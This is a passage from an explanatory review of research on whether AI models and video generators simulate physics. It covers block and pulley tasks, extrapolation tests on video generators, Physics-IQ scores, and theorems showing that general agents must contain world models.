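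The models transferred less well when the picture changed. Models that could move the top block perfectly scored about 0 out of 20 when asked to move a block on the floor sideways, although the task required the same kind of answer, only with a larger distance. On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, the models trained to judge stability were right only about 60% of the time, below the human average.

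Neither training method was reliably better. Reinforcement learning led to more transfer from moving the top block to judging stability, but in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model only imitation helped. Imitation was also much better when the model had learned to move a block sideways and up and then had to move it only sideways. After imitation, the model earned 19.3 points out of 20. After reinforcement learning it earned 5.4, partly because it kept giving two numbers when the task called for one.

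The researchers also tried to get an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to combine two skills. They trained it to move a block sideways on the floor and then to judge whether towers with a misplaced top block were stable. It still couldn't move the top block, though it had practised sideways moves and had seen those towers.

### Information the model does not use

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found that linear probes could read both the top block's offset and the tower's stability from layers throughout Qwen3-VL-8B, before and after training with either method. The model therefore seems to have had the information it needed for both questions but failed to use it, much as people could catch the pendulum's ball but not draw its path. But the camera never moved and the rest of each tower was neat, so a few pixels near the middle of the picture were enough to show whether the tower was stable. A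 probe could succeed by reading those pixels, even if the model did not represent the offset.

There is better evidence that training left the models with something reusable. The researchers took copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had learned to move the top block, some by imitation and some by reinforcement, and gave them and the original model up to 100 steps of imitation training on questions about stability. The original model needed 25 steps to reach 50% accuracy, while every imitation-trained copy passed 50% within five. Part of this advantage came from knowing how to format an answer, but after 100 steps the original model formatted all its answers correctly and was still less accurate than the copies. The imitation-trained copies reached 78–84%, and the reinforcement-trained copies reached 59–75%.

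Earlier practice therefore made the second task easier to learn. A model with a simulator should have been able to answer straight away, unless its only difficulty was expressing the answer. Longer reinforcement learning on the first task also tended to reduce the benefit, which suggests that the model was becoming more specialized.

These experiments do not show what larger models could do with more varied training. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only small add-on components, not all the weights. Most of the models also learned only one narrow task, which may have encouraged shortcuts, as a small vocabulary did in Li and Webb's puzzles. Within this setting, though, training for up to 48,000 steps did not help, and neither did letting a model reason in writing before it answered.

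### Counting pulleys

Some language models do badly on new problems because they rely on a cue that usually gives the right answer. Robertson and Wolff (2025) looked for such a cue in *LLM world models are mental*, using pulley systems, which Hegarty had used to study simulation in people. A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a load. In a simple system, it equals the number of rope sections that hold up the load, so a load of 100 newtons on two sections needs a pull of 50 newtons. A pulley that only redirects the rope does not increase the mechanical advantage.

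The researchers gave four models from 2023 and 2024 810 diagrams of pulley systems, written as drawing commands instead of pictures. The mechanical advantage was always one of five values from 1 to 5. The models gave the exact answer 23–26% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Their estimates tended to rise with the true value, but mainly because they followed the number of pulleys. When the researchers controlled for the number of pulleys and other features, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose with the true mechanical advantage, and the number of pulleys had a much stronger effect.

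Two further experiments compared systems with the same number of pulleys. In the first, the models had to choose between a working system and a jumble of the same parts. They were right 81% of the time, and their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.8 out of 1. Their explanations were often wrong even when their choices were right. GPT-4 once justified a correct choice by claiming that the working system had more pulleys.

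In the second comparison, both systems looked properly connected, but in one, pulling the rope put no force on the load. GPT-4o was right 55% of the time, with an F1 of 0.46, and Claude 3 Opus was right 46% of the time. GPT-4o was probably guessing, because getting a diagram right with the working system on the left made it no more likely to get that diagram right when the two systems swapped sides. Simulating the pull along the rope would have shown that the load never moved. The models could apparently tell a tidy diagram from an untidy one without being able to work out what the machine would do.

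### Default answers in vision-language models

Models of the same period also had trouble with pulleys shown in pictures. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 models on 155 picture problems about pulleys, gears, levers, liquids, stability and motion. The models averaged about 50% on pulleys, while people scored nearly 90%. Larger models did better overall, but not on gears or liquids. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the pulley results apply to the models of 2023 and 2024, not the leading models of late 2026.

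In a larger study, *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar reliance on cues. They showed 112 models frames from videos in which, for example, someone pours a liquid into a glass of a different shape, and asked whether the amount was still the same. As a check, each video had a matching one in which the amount did change.

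The models' accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%, compared with 98% for people. Guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%, but always answering "the same" would average 50%, because it would be right whenever the amount stayed the same and wrong whenever it changed. The models showed a similar tendency, as those that did better when the amount stayed the same generally did worse when it changed (a correlation of −0.51). Of the 112 models, 82 got both answers in a matched pair right less than 10% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

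"Pouring doesn't change the amount" is a good rule, like the rule that things stay in a closed container, but it holds only if nobody adds or removes anything. Many of the models seem to have applied it whether or not that condition was met. Giving them more frames from each video did not help.

### Adding a simulation step

If a model answers from habit or from what it has read, researchers can give it a separate simulator. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*, from October 2026, describes a system that answers questions about flowing liquids and bouncing balls. Either a vision-language model reasons about the question in writing, or a video generator continues the scene from a still picture and the model reads the answer from the new video. If the question is where a liquid would flow without a certain stick, an image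 editor first removes the stick from the picture.

Simulation helped most with these what-if questions. For liquids, it raised accuracy by 10 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro and by 17 points with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. But written reasoning was 27 points better than simulation on questions about the properties of bouncing balls, such as whether one deforms more easily than another. This fits Davis and colleagues' argument that running a scene forward is a poor way to infer an object's hidden properties. Neither method was consistently better at predicting what would happen next.

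The researchers therefore trained a small network to choose a method for each question. They had the model answer every training question five times by each method, and calculated

y = p_sim/(p_sim + p_written)

where p_sim and p_written are the average scores for simulation and writing. The network learns to predict y from the question and the first frame, and chooses simulation if its prediction is above 0.53. For example, if simulation is right three times out of five and writing twice, y is 0.6 and simulation is worth using. If both are right three times, y is 0.5 and the system should use writing, because it costs less. This is a simple form of the trade-off between usefulness and cost that Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum proposed for people.

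Choosing this way gave the best average accuracy with both models. A network trained on the small model's results also worked for Gemini 3 Pro. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro whether a question needed simulation, it nearly always answered no, so its answers were a poor guide to when simulation would help.

Even with simulation, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 54% on what-if questions about liquids when it used little reasoning to read the video, and 44% when it used more. The video generator produces the motion and the language model only interprets it, so the answers depend on whether the generator gets the physics right.

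## Video generators outside the range of their training

A video generator looks like a simulator because it turns a starting picture into a series of later states. It could do this by following a law of motion or by using a heuristic, such as imitating the most similar training videos. A generator that follows a law should stay accurate when a speed, mass or period falls outside the training range, while one that uses a heuristic should make larger errors.

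### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran an early controlled test of this. They trained generators from scratch on simple two-dimensional animations of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball flying sideways and falling. Given three frames, each generator produced the rest of the video, and the researchers measured the balls' speeds from its pixels.

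For the rolling ball, the correct rule is very simple:

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁

where xₜ is the ball's position in frame t. The rule works at any speed, so a network that had learned it would not need to have seen that speed before. After training on 3 million videos, a 310-million-parameter model had an average speed error of 0.012 inside the training range, barely above the 0.010 that came from the measuring method itself. Outside the range its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data did not reliably help. A smaller model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

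To see what the models did instead of following the rule, the researchers trained one only on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4.0). Given a ball at an in-between speed, it tended to slow the ball down or speed it up towards a trained speed. Another model, trained only on fast balls moving right, made slow balls move too fast. When the training set also included mirror images of the videos, slow balls moving right sometimes reversed and moved left.

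Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example. This explanation fits the results fairly well, but how well depends on what "closest" means. By velocity alone, a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. The explanation accounts for the reversals only if direction had little influence on the model's comparison, perhaps because a slow ball hardly moves in three frames.

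The models also did more than copy. When the researchers narrowed the gap in the training speeds, the model got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions, it did well on missing combinations of speeds if trained combinations surrounded them. The models seem to have interpolated between examples that were close together and relied on familiar ones elsewhere.

### Colour before shape

Kang and colleagues also tested which features the models used to match a new scene to those in training. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the object changed shape immediately after the given frames to match the training objects of its colour. In similar tests with other pairs of features, colour was the most likely to stay fixed, followed by size, speed and shape.

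This test broke a link between colour and shape that had held in every training video. "Objects keep their shape" and "blue things are square" both fitted those videos, and the model followed the second rule. A physics engine would preserve the object's shape, because it carries that shape forward from one state to the next. The tests involving speed are stronger evidence against a learned law, because the models changed an object's speed to suit its colour or size.

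The models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. In separate animations, each scene contained a red ball and four out of eight kinds of object, such as jars and bars, which gives 70 possible sets. The researchers kept ten sets for testing and checked by eye how many of the generated videos broke physical laws. The share that did so was 67% after training on six sets, 18% after 30 and 10% after 60. The number of training videos grew with the number of sets, so the results don't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But the model trained on six sets did as well as the others on familiar sets, so its errors on new sets were not simply due to too little training. Variety also helped in Li and Webb's word puzzles.

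### Asking for a particular gravity

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* used small models trained only on animations. In *PHYSWEEP*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested three ready-made generators, LTX-Video, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter. They gave each one a starting picture and a prompt that implied a value for a physical quantity, such as gravity, friction or how well a ball bounces. For example, a prompt could imply the strength of gravity by placing the scene on the Moon or Jupiter. They then calculated the actual value from the motion in the video. The same method recovered the correct values almost perfectly from videos made by an ordinary simulator.

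The researchers compared two explanations for failures outside the everyday range. If a generator clamps to familiar cases, then for high values

measured value = min(requested value, edge of the familiar range)

If it drifts back towards a single default, then

measured value = α × requested value + (1 − α) × default

where α is 1 if the generator follows the request and 0 if it ignores it. The everyday range for gravity was 5 to 15 m/s². Asked for 25, a generator that clamps should produce 15, and one that always returns to Earth's gravity should produce 9.8.

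Neither explanation fitted any of the eight cases with enough usable data. In CogVideoX, the acceleration of falling objects depended on the random seed, the number that determines a video's starting noise. Objects fell at about 11.4 m/s² with one seed and about 7.1 m/s² with another, whatever the prompt requested. The average, 9.25 m/s², looks like slightly weak Earth gravity, although neither seed produced it. Balls in CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter bounced almost perfectly regardless of the prompt. In five of the eight cases, there was strong evidence that the seed fixed the measured value.

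These results don't show much about new ranges, because the generators also failed to follow requests inside the everyday range. They may have a law of motion but no way to connect it to words. Probes can accurately read a ball's velocity from inside CogVideoX, so it may represent motion well without the prompt controlling that motion. Many of the falls also fitted a parabola closely, so the acceleration was correctly constant, although its value was wrong. But pictures worked no better than words. When DynamiCrafter was given a second picture showing how far the object should have fallen halfway through, the object hardly fell at all.

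The evidence is also patchy. Khanbayov and Kurban excluded videos whose motion did not fit the relevant law, and 10 of the 18 combinations of generator and quantity produced no usable video. The generators were fairly old by late 2026, and the plain synthetic scenes were unlike their training videos.

### A lamp in an earthquake

More recent generators can produce motion that follows physical laws much more closely after training on one kind of motion. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, trained small add-on components for six of them, including Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, on 5,206 animations of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling. Each generator received the first frame and the ceiling's movement, and had to produce 12 seconds of video of the lamp swinging. The training objective measured only how well the output matched the videos and contained no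 physical equations.

The lamp's angle θ follows

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ

where u is the ceiling's position, L the effective length of the pendulum, ζ a small amount of damping, and ω² = g/L. Each prime stands for a rate of change. The researchers tested three consequences of this equation and of the lamp's rigid rod.

| Consequence | Size in training, relative to the swing | Generators that reproduced it |
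|---|---|---|
| The lamp swings most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm | the swing itself | 6 of 6 |
| The lamp rises along the arc of a circle | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Wide swings take longer than narrow ones | 0.74% | 5 of 6, after seeing 2 seconds of motion |

The percentages compare squared displacements. For the third consequence, the period is roughly

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ₀ is the widest angle in radians. A 60° swing therefore takes about 7% longer than a 10° swing. A generator could have copied the longer period from the two seconds of motion it had just seen. To check, the researchers replaced those two seconds with a false swing that ended in the same frame but whose period did not depend on its width. The generators still lengthened the period nearly as much.

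The training lamps had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, but some test lamps fell outside that range, at 0.70 or 1.76 metres. By the formula 2π√(L/g), a 1.76-metre lamp has a natural period of 2.66 seconds, while a generator that copied the nearest training lamp would give it a period of 2.47 seconds. The researchers worked out which length best fitted each generated swing. For Wan, Hunyuan and a third generator, Helios, the fitted length was outside the training range in the correct direction in every test. Wan's typical error was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14–17% away.

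This is good evidence against copying the nearest case, but a fairly simple rule could also pass the test. A straight line through the periods of the shortest and longest training lamps predicts 2.70 seconds for the 1.76-metre lamp, which is only 1.5% too long. A 3-metre lamp would be a better test, because the law predicts a period of 3.47 seconds, the straight line predicts 3.87 and copying the nearest training lamp predicts 2.47.

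Other results are harder to explain with a line fitted to periods. Although every training video showed only one lamp, three of the generators could make two or three objects of different lengths each swing at its own rhythm. When the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking partway through, Wan followed 60 of 63 changes accurately.

Earlier training on ordinary video probably helped. Li, Wang and colleagues also trained two networks on the lamp videos from scratch. These networks had only about half of Wan's error on a set of validation cases, but this low error on familiar cases was a poor guide to success on new ones. Their fitted lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, and they merged three lamps into one in the middle of the picture. The 2024 models had also started from scratch, which may partly explain why they did so badly on new speeds.

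### What the generators could not carry forward

A generator can reproduce a physical law from one input and fail to apply it from another. When Hunyuan received only a single picture of a lamp released from rest at 60°, it left the lamp frozen at that angle. When it first received two seconds of correct swinging that ended in the same position, it made the lamp swing with the right change in period. A pendulum's motion depends on its position and velocity, and Hunyuan apparently could not set up a state of rest at such an unusual angle. Only Wan lengthened the period correctly from a single picture, with three of four seeds.

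The generators also had trouble carrying the state from one window to the next. They produced the 12 seconds in six windows, each starting from the last two seconds of their own output. Replacing that output with the true frames removed 61–76% of the horizontal error after the first window. If the errors in different windows had been independent, the total error would have grown to only about 2.4 times its initial size after six windows. It actually grew almost in proportion to the number of windows, partly because the generated motion tended to lag slightly behind the true motion in each window, and the lag carried over to the next.

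Brief events were also a weakness. The researchers trained another copy of Wan on several systems, including a block that rocks during an earthquake and loses speed each time it hits the floor. In the generated videos, the block lost at most 31% as much speed as it should have. Even when each window started from the true frames, it lost less than half the correct amount.

### Scenes that combine several laws

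In a chain of events, each motion has to start from the state in which the previous one ended. For example, a ball that rolls down a slope and flies off the end should begin its flight at the speed it reached on the slope. *Apple-π* (2026) compares such scenes with ones that involve a single law, using 400 videos and 11 models. The first frame of each scene is labelled with quantities such as mass and starting speed. A model has to read the labels, pick out the objects, choose the right formula, predict the scene at a given moment and generate the whole motion. The five video generators scored as follows, out of 1.

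| Generator | Scenes with one law | Scenes with several laws | Generating the whole motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.485 | 0.389 | 0.315 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.201 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.341 | 0.235 | 0.160 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.288 | 0.200 | 0.149 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.155 |

The single-law column averages the scores for gravity, momentum and Newton's first law. All five generators did worse when a scene combined several laws, although the difference was tiny for VBVR-Wan2.2. Seedance 2.0 had the highest overall average of the five, 0.473. Two image generators, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, averaged about 0.70 but scored only about 0.41 on the motion task, where they produced images of a few separate moments instead of a video.

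*Apple-π* attributes the lower scores on combined scenes to models losing the state between one law and the next. The lamp experiments make this plausible, but a combined scene also has more motions to get wrong, so scores should fall even if a model passes the state on perfectly. The first two columns also include tasks such as writing out a formula, on which Wan2.2 scored 0.009. A more direct test would be to give a model the correct state at the end of the slope and score only the flight, much like replacing the lamp generators' output with true frames.

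### Realistic pictures and correct physics

How a generated video looks is a poor guide to its physics, though people usually judge it that way. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. They filmed 66 experiments, including one with a rubber duck in a gap in a row of dominoes, twice from three angles. A generator is given the beginning of a recording and has to produce the next five seconds. Its score depends on where, when and how much things move, and on how closely the pixels match. A score of 100 means the video is as close to the recording as a second recording of the same experiment.

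The best of the eight models tested scored 29.5. Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, but its videos looked the most realistic. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly picked the generated video from a pair only 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to chance. Across the eight models, realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated (r = −0.46, p = 0.249). With so few models, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant, so this result doesn't show that the two are unrelated. Sora also lost points for cutting between camera angles, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a failure of physics.

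Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar mismatch when they asked an AI model to rate how plausible their videos looked. The ratings were almost unrelated to how well the motion fitted a physical law. One video whose motion dissolved into noise got 5 out of 5, while a clean fall got 1.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear prompts for 69 of the Physics-IQ benchmark's 198 test videos and irrelevant movements in 59. They corrected these problems and changed the scoring formula, which considerably altered the ranking of six generators. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. For example, Wan2.2-14B scores 38.3 on the original version, according to *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026), but 32.2 on the corrected one.

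O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2026), in *K2V*, report these scores on the corrected version.

| System | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| K2V with Wan2.2-14B | 55.0 |
| FLUX 3 | 51.1 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.7 |
| Wan2.2-14B alone | 32.2 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |

K2V adds a language model that predicts what will happen and directs an image editor to draw the important moments. Wan2.2, without further training, then fills in the motion between these pictures, using a written description of the events as well. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video only because the prompt specified that it would. K2V deliberately gives the generator the predicted events, so its score reflects the language model's physical reasoning as well as the generator's.

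### Stepping without a law

O'Mahony and colleagues argue that most video generators need such help because a diffusion model refines all the frames of a clip together, which limits how long a chain of dependent calculations it can perform. The language model in K2V supplies this chain by planning each picture from the one before. When the researchers kept only the first and last pictures, the system still scored 48.6 on one camera view, compared with 56.0 for the full method. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing the ending, although the language model had to plan the earlier moments to reach it. Some balls also rolled along curved paths between correct pictures, so getting the important moments right did not ensure that the motion between them followed physical laws.

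Computing in steps would not guarantee that motion obeys physical laws either. A program could store thousands of clips and build a video one frame at a time, each time finding the stored pair of frames most like the last two and adding the frame that came next in that clip. In familiar scenes it might look like a good simulator. But a ball moving at an unfamiliar speed would soon shift to a speed from the stored clips, much as in the 2024 experiments.

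Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a system follows a law and whether it steps forward from its current state. They can test the first with conditions outside the training range, and the second by changing the current state and seeing what follows. When Li, Wang and colleagues froze the lamp in the two seconds of video before a window, the generators' errors rose about tenfold, so the generators were using the motion in that earlier video. When the researchers made each window start sooner after the last one, Wan's swings died away up to twice as fast, although a real lamp's damping cannot depend on how a generator divides up the video. The length of the time step can change the damping in an ordinary simulator too. Kang and colleagues found evidence that their models did not follow a general law of motion, but they made no such changes partway through a video, so their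 results don't show how the models got from one frame to the next.

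## Agents given new goals: what is proved and what is measured

Unlike a video generator, which only has to continue a scene, an agent also has to choose what to do in it, so researchers can give the agent a new goal in a familiar environment. Training on one narrow task may not help much with the next, as with the models that learned to move blocks but were then much less accurate at judging towers. For agents that already succeed at a wide range of goals, however, there is a proof about what their behaviour must contain.

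### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good at enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. An older theorem, published by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby in 1970, is famous for a similar conclusion, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But as Richens and colleagues point out, any fixed policy counts as a model under that theorem, even one that takes the same action in every state. Their own theorem concerns a more substantial model, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

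The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probabilities never change, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain these together or offer alternatives. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest chain, which is three here.

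The agent is a policy that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns one action. Its failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

This must hold for every goal up to depth n. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent learned or what is inside it.

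From the policy alone, an experimenter can then calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/9) ≈ 0.24 at n = 11 and √(0.5/90) ≈ 0.07 at n = 101. The first bound is not very informative, since the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) on goals of depth 1,001, the bound is still about 0.07.

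The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability, so the agent may never have learned that the event can happen.

### How either-or goals reveal a probability

In the proof, the agent has to make a bet. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a hatch 70% of the time. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can step left and then have the hatch open at most r times in ten presses, or step right and then have it open more than r times. The robot can't influence whether a press opens the hatch, so its only real decision is whether to step left or right.

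| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The experimenter repeats this with every r from 0 to 10 and sees the best possible robot switch from right to left at 7. Seven is therefore the median number of openings, and the hatch's probability must be near 0.7. More presses would give a finer estimate. A robot with δ = 0.1 would also have to switch at 7. One with δ = 0.5 could step the wrong way at 6 or 7, because the worse alternative at those values is still more than half as likely as the better one, so its choices would give a less precise estimate.

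Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The estimates still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy need not contain any information about the size of the transition probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If the left button opens a door more often than the right one, the agent presses left, whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 2% and 1%. The agent might still have a detailed world model, but nobody could infer one from its choices.

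### Encoding a probability without simulating

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This is right if it means that general agents need the information in a world model. A model-free agent that stores separate totals for enough different goals has, in effect, stored the transition probabilities too. But the theorem shows only that the policy contains a world model. They say explicitly that it does not show how the agent uses that model.

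The robot could pass the hatch test with the rule "step left if r is 7 or more, otherwise step right". This is a heuristic, since it goes straight from one feature of the goal to an action, yet an experimenter can read 0.7 from it. The proof needs only about n goals of this kind for each transition, so a large enough set of such rules would meet its requirements, even if nothing in the agent represented a scene and moved it forward in time. The theorem shows that general competence requires information about the environment, but leaves open whether it requires simulation.

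A list of rules is a less plausible explanation if the agent can handle every goal up to depth n. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with n, so no list could keep covering them all as n increases. As with the billion ways of stacking ten blocks, this variety suggests that the agent uses something more compact, possibly a simulator, but the proof doesn't show this.

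Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state, provided that δ is below ½. He also shows that simpler goals are enough. For instance, the robot's goal could be either to step left and have the hatch stay shut on the next press, or to step right and have it open on each of the next s presses. Stepping left has a 30% chance of success, while stepping right has a 34% chance for s = 3 and a 24% chance for s = 4, so an optimal robot steps right for three presses and left for four. Those two choices show that the hatch's chance of opening is between 68% and 72%.

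The extension also shows that these goals require little planning. After the first step, an optimal agent can move at random, because it will eventually reach the button and there is no penalty for being slow. It only has to work out which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick. Finding a short route through a building is a much harder problem than the one the robot faces at the hatch, and success at it might be better evidence of simulation, though the theorem does not depend on such success.

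### Changed environments and hidden conditions

In a related result from 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, a model of what affects what.

Adapting to changes in an environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in it. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp and a fan at the same moment. An agent can achieve any goal involving them if it knows they come on together. If someone then removes the bulb, the agent also needs to know whether the fan gets its power through the lamp. So an agent that passes every new-goal test could still fail when a change makes a cue unreliable, and its failure would not show that it lacked a world model of the original environment.

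Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider agents that aren't told which version of an environment they are in. Imagine a fork where the left path is better if the ground is dry and the right path is better if it is icy, but the fork looks the same either way. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both conditions must arrive at the fork with different memories. If 0 means that the two sets of possible memories are equally likely in both conditions, and 1 means that they have nothing in common, the distance between them is at least

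1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε/(ργᵗg)

Here ε is how far the agent's average reward may fall short of the best possible, g is the reward lost by a wrong turn, ρ is the smallest chance that a nearly optimal agent reaches the fork, and γᵗ discounts for the time it takes to get there. Suppose that a wrong turn loses 20 points, the agent may fall short by 1 point, it always reaches the fork, and discounting is negligible. Each η is then 0.05, and the distance is at least 0.9.

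An agent can meet the requirement by remembering a single fact, though, such as that it slipped earlier, and following the rule "if you slipped, go right". Yamin and colleagues can recover transition probabilities from memory only if they also assume that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of every action for a set of extra goals, each of which tests a prediction one step ahead. Much of the result comes from that assumption, because an agent that can value all those goals can already predict the next step.

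### When a world model absorbs its training goal

Having a separate simulator doesn't guarantee success with new goals either. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested systems that simulate before they act. In each system, a network predicts the result of an action, and a planner uses these predictions to compare sequences of actions. The planner evaluates 300 sequences, generates new ones similar to the best 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds. It then carries out 25 steps before planning again.

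The networks learned from recordings of experts pushing a T-shaped block into position, a task called Push-T. In one new task, Avoid-T, the agent has to avoid the block. The positions and movements in Avoid-T all lie within the range of the training data, but many combinations of position and movement are rare in that data because experts far from the block nearly always moved towards it.

A network can exploit this habit. If T(s′ | s, a) is the true effect of action a and π(a | s) is how often the expert takes that action in state s, then what usually happens next in the recordings is

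T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

A network that learns T^π can predict the recordings well while ignoring the action. A planner cannot use such a network to predict what would happen if the agent did something else.

| Success rate | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% |
| DINO-WM | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% |
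| DriftWorld | 43.3% | 0% | 19.3% |
| Three networks given the true positions | 89–93% | 99–100% | 54–71% |

The first four systems work from pictures. (A fifth, IRASim, scored only 5% even on Push-T.) Unlike Avoid-T, Stack-T requires contact with the block.

Nam and colleagues tested whether the networks were ignoring actions by keeping a state fixed, replacing the expert's action with others, and measuring how much the prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the experts had behaved most predictably. This fits the explanation above, but the experts' habits can't be the whole cause, because the networks given the true positions had learned from the same experts and were almost perfect on Avoid-T. How a network turns pictures into an internal state also seems to matter. Sensorimotor World Model has much the same design as LeWorldModel, but its training also requires that the action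 be recoverable from successive internal states, which makes it harder for the network to discard the effects of actions. It did as well on Avoid-T as on Push-T.

All the systems had difficulty with contact. Even with the true positions, success rates fell on Stack-T, and on a different task one network succeeded 74% of the time when inserting a peg but only 17% when extracting it. Nam and colleagues suggest that free movement is easier to recombine because an action has much the same effect wherever the agent is, while touching an object changes what the action does. Some of the drop could also be because the new tasks are harder in themselves. But Avoid-T seems easier than Push-T when the positions are known, which makes the failures of the picture-based systems more striking.

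DriftWorld's average prediction error was 29% lower on Avoid-T than on Push-T, yet its success rate fell from 43% to zero. An error averaged over a whole picture can be small even when a detail the task depends on, such as the agent's position, is wrong.

In the standard formula for value, an agent can take on a new goal by replacing the reward R and keeping the world model P. The planners did this, but their P came from recordings of people who all had the old goal, so it partly reflected that goal.

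### Language models that predict a household

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had better results with language models as world models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the replies of text games. In ALFWorld, which is set in a house, the player types an action such as opening a drawer, and the game describes the result. After training on 40,000 recorded games played by GPT-4o, both models predicted the game's next reply word for word more than 99.7% of the time.

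The researchers then let seven language-model agents play inside the predicted world and replayed the agents' actions in the real game. These are the average success rates with the Qwen world model.

| House | Playing the real game | Playing in the predicted world | Replaying those actions in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| Familiar rooms, new layout | 53.6% | 48.7% | 50.6% |
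| New room types or layouts | 56.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

In all three cases, actions chosen in the predicted world worked about 94–96% as often as actions chosen in the real game. This measures how useful the predictions were rather than how accurate each one was, since a wrong prediction does no harm if no agent acts on it. The world model received a full description of each house at the start, so it didn't have to infer where anything was. It still had to apply rules such as "a closed drawer hides its contents" to new arrangements, and it evidently could.

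Changes in the players' behaviour caused more problems. In SciWorld, a game about simple science experiments, the researchers trained one world model on 4,000 games by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 games from each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, replayed actions succeeded 49% as often as real play with the first model and 81% as often with the second. GPT-4o-mini rarely won, so this comparison rests on few successes. Across all four agents that contributed no training games, the average rose from 83% with the first model to 91% with the second.

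These results are compatible with the failures on Avoid-T. In the household tests, the agents behaved much as GPT-4o had, but in different rooms, whereas on Avoid-T the behaviour changed and the surroundings stayed the same. Recordings of one skilled player contain little information about what happens when someone plays differently. The text games also state the relevant facts in words, so the language model doesn't have to work out the state from a picture, a step that seems to have caused much of the trouble on Avoid-T.

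### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

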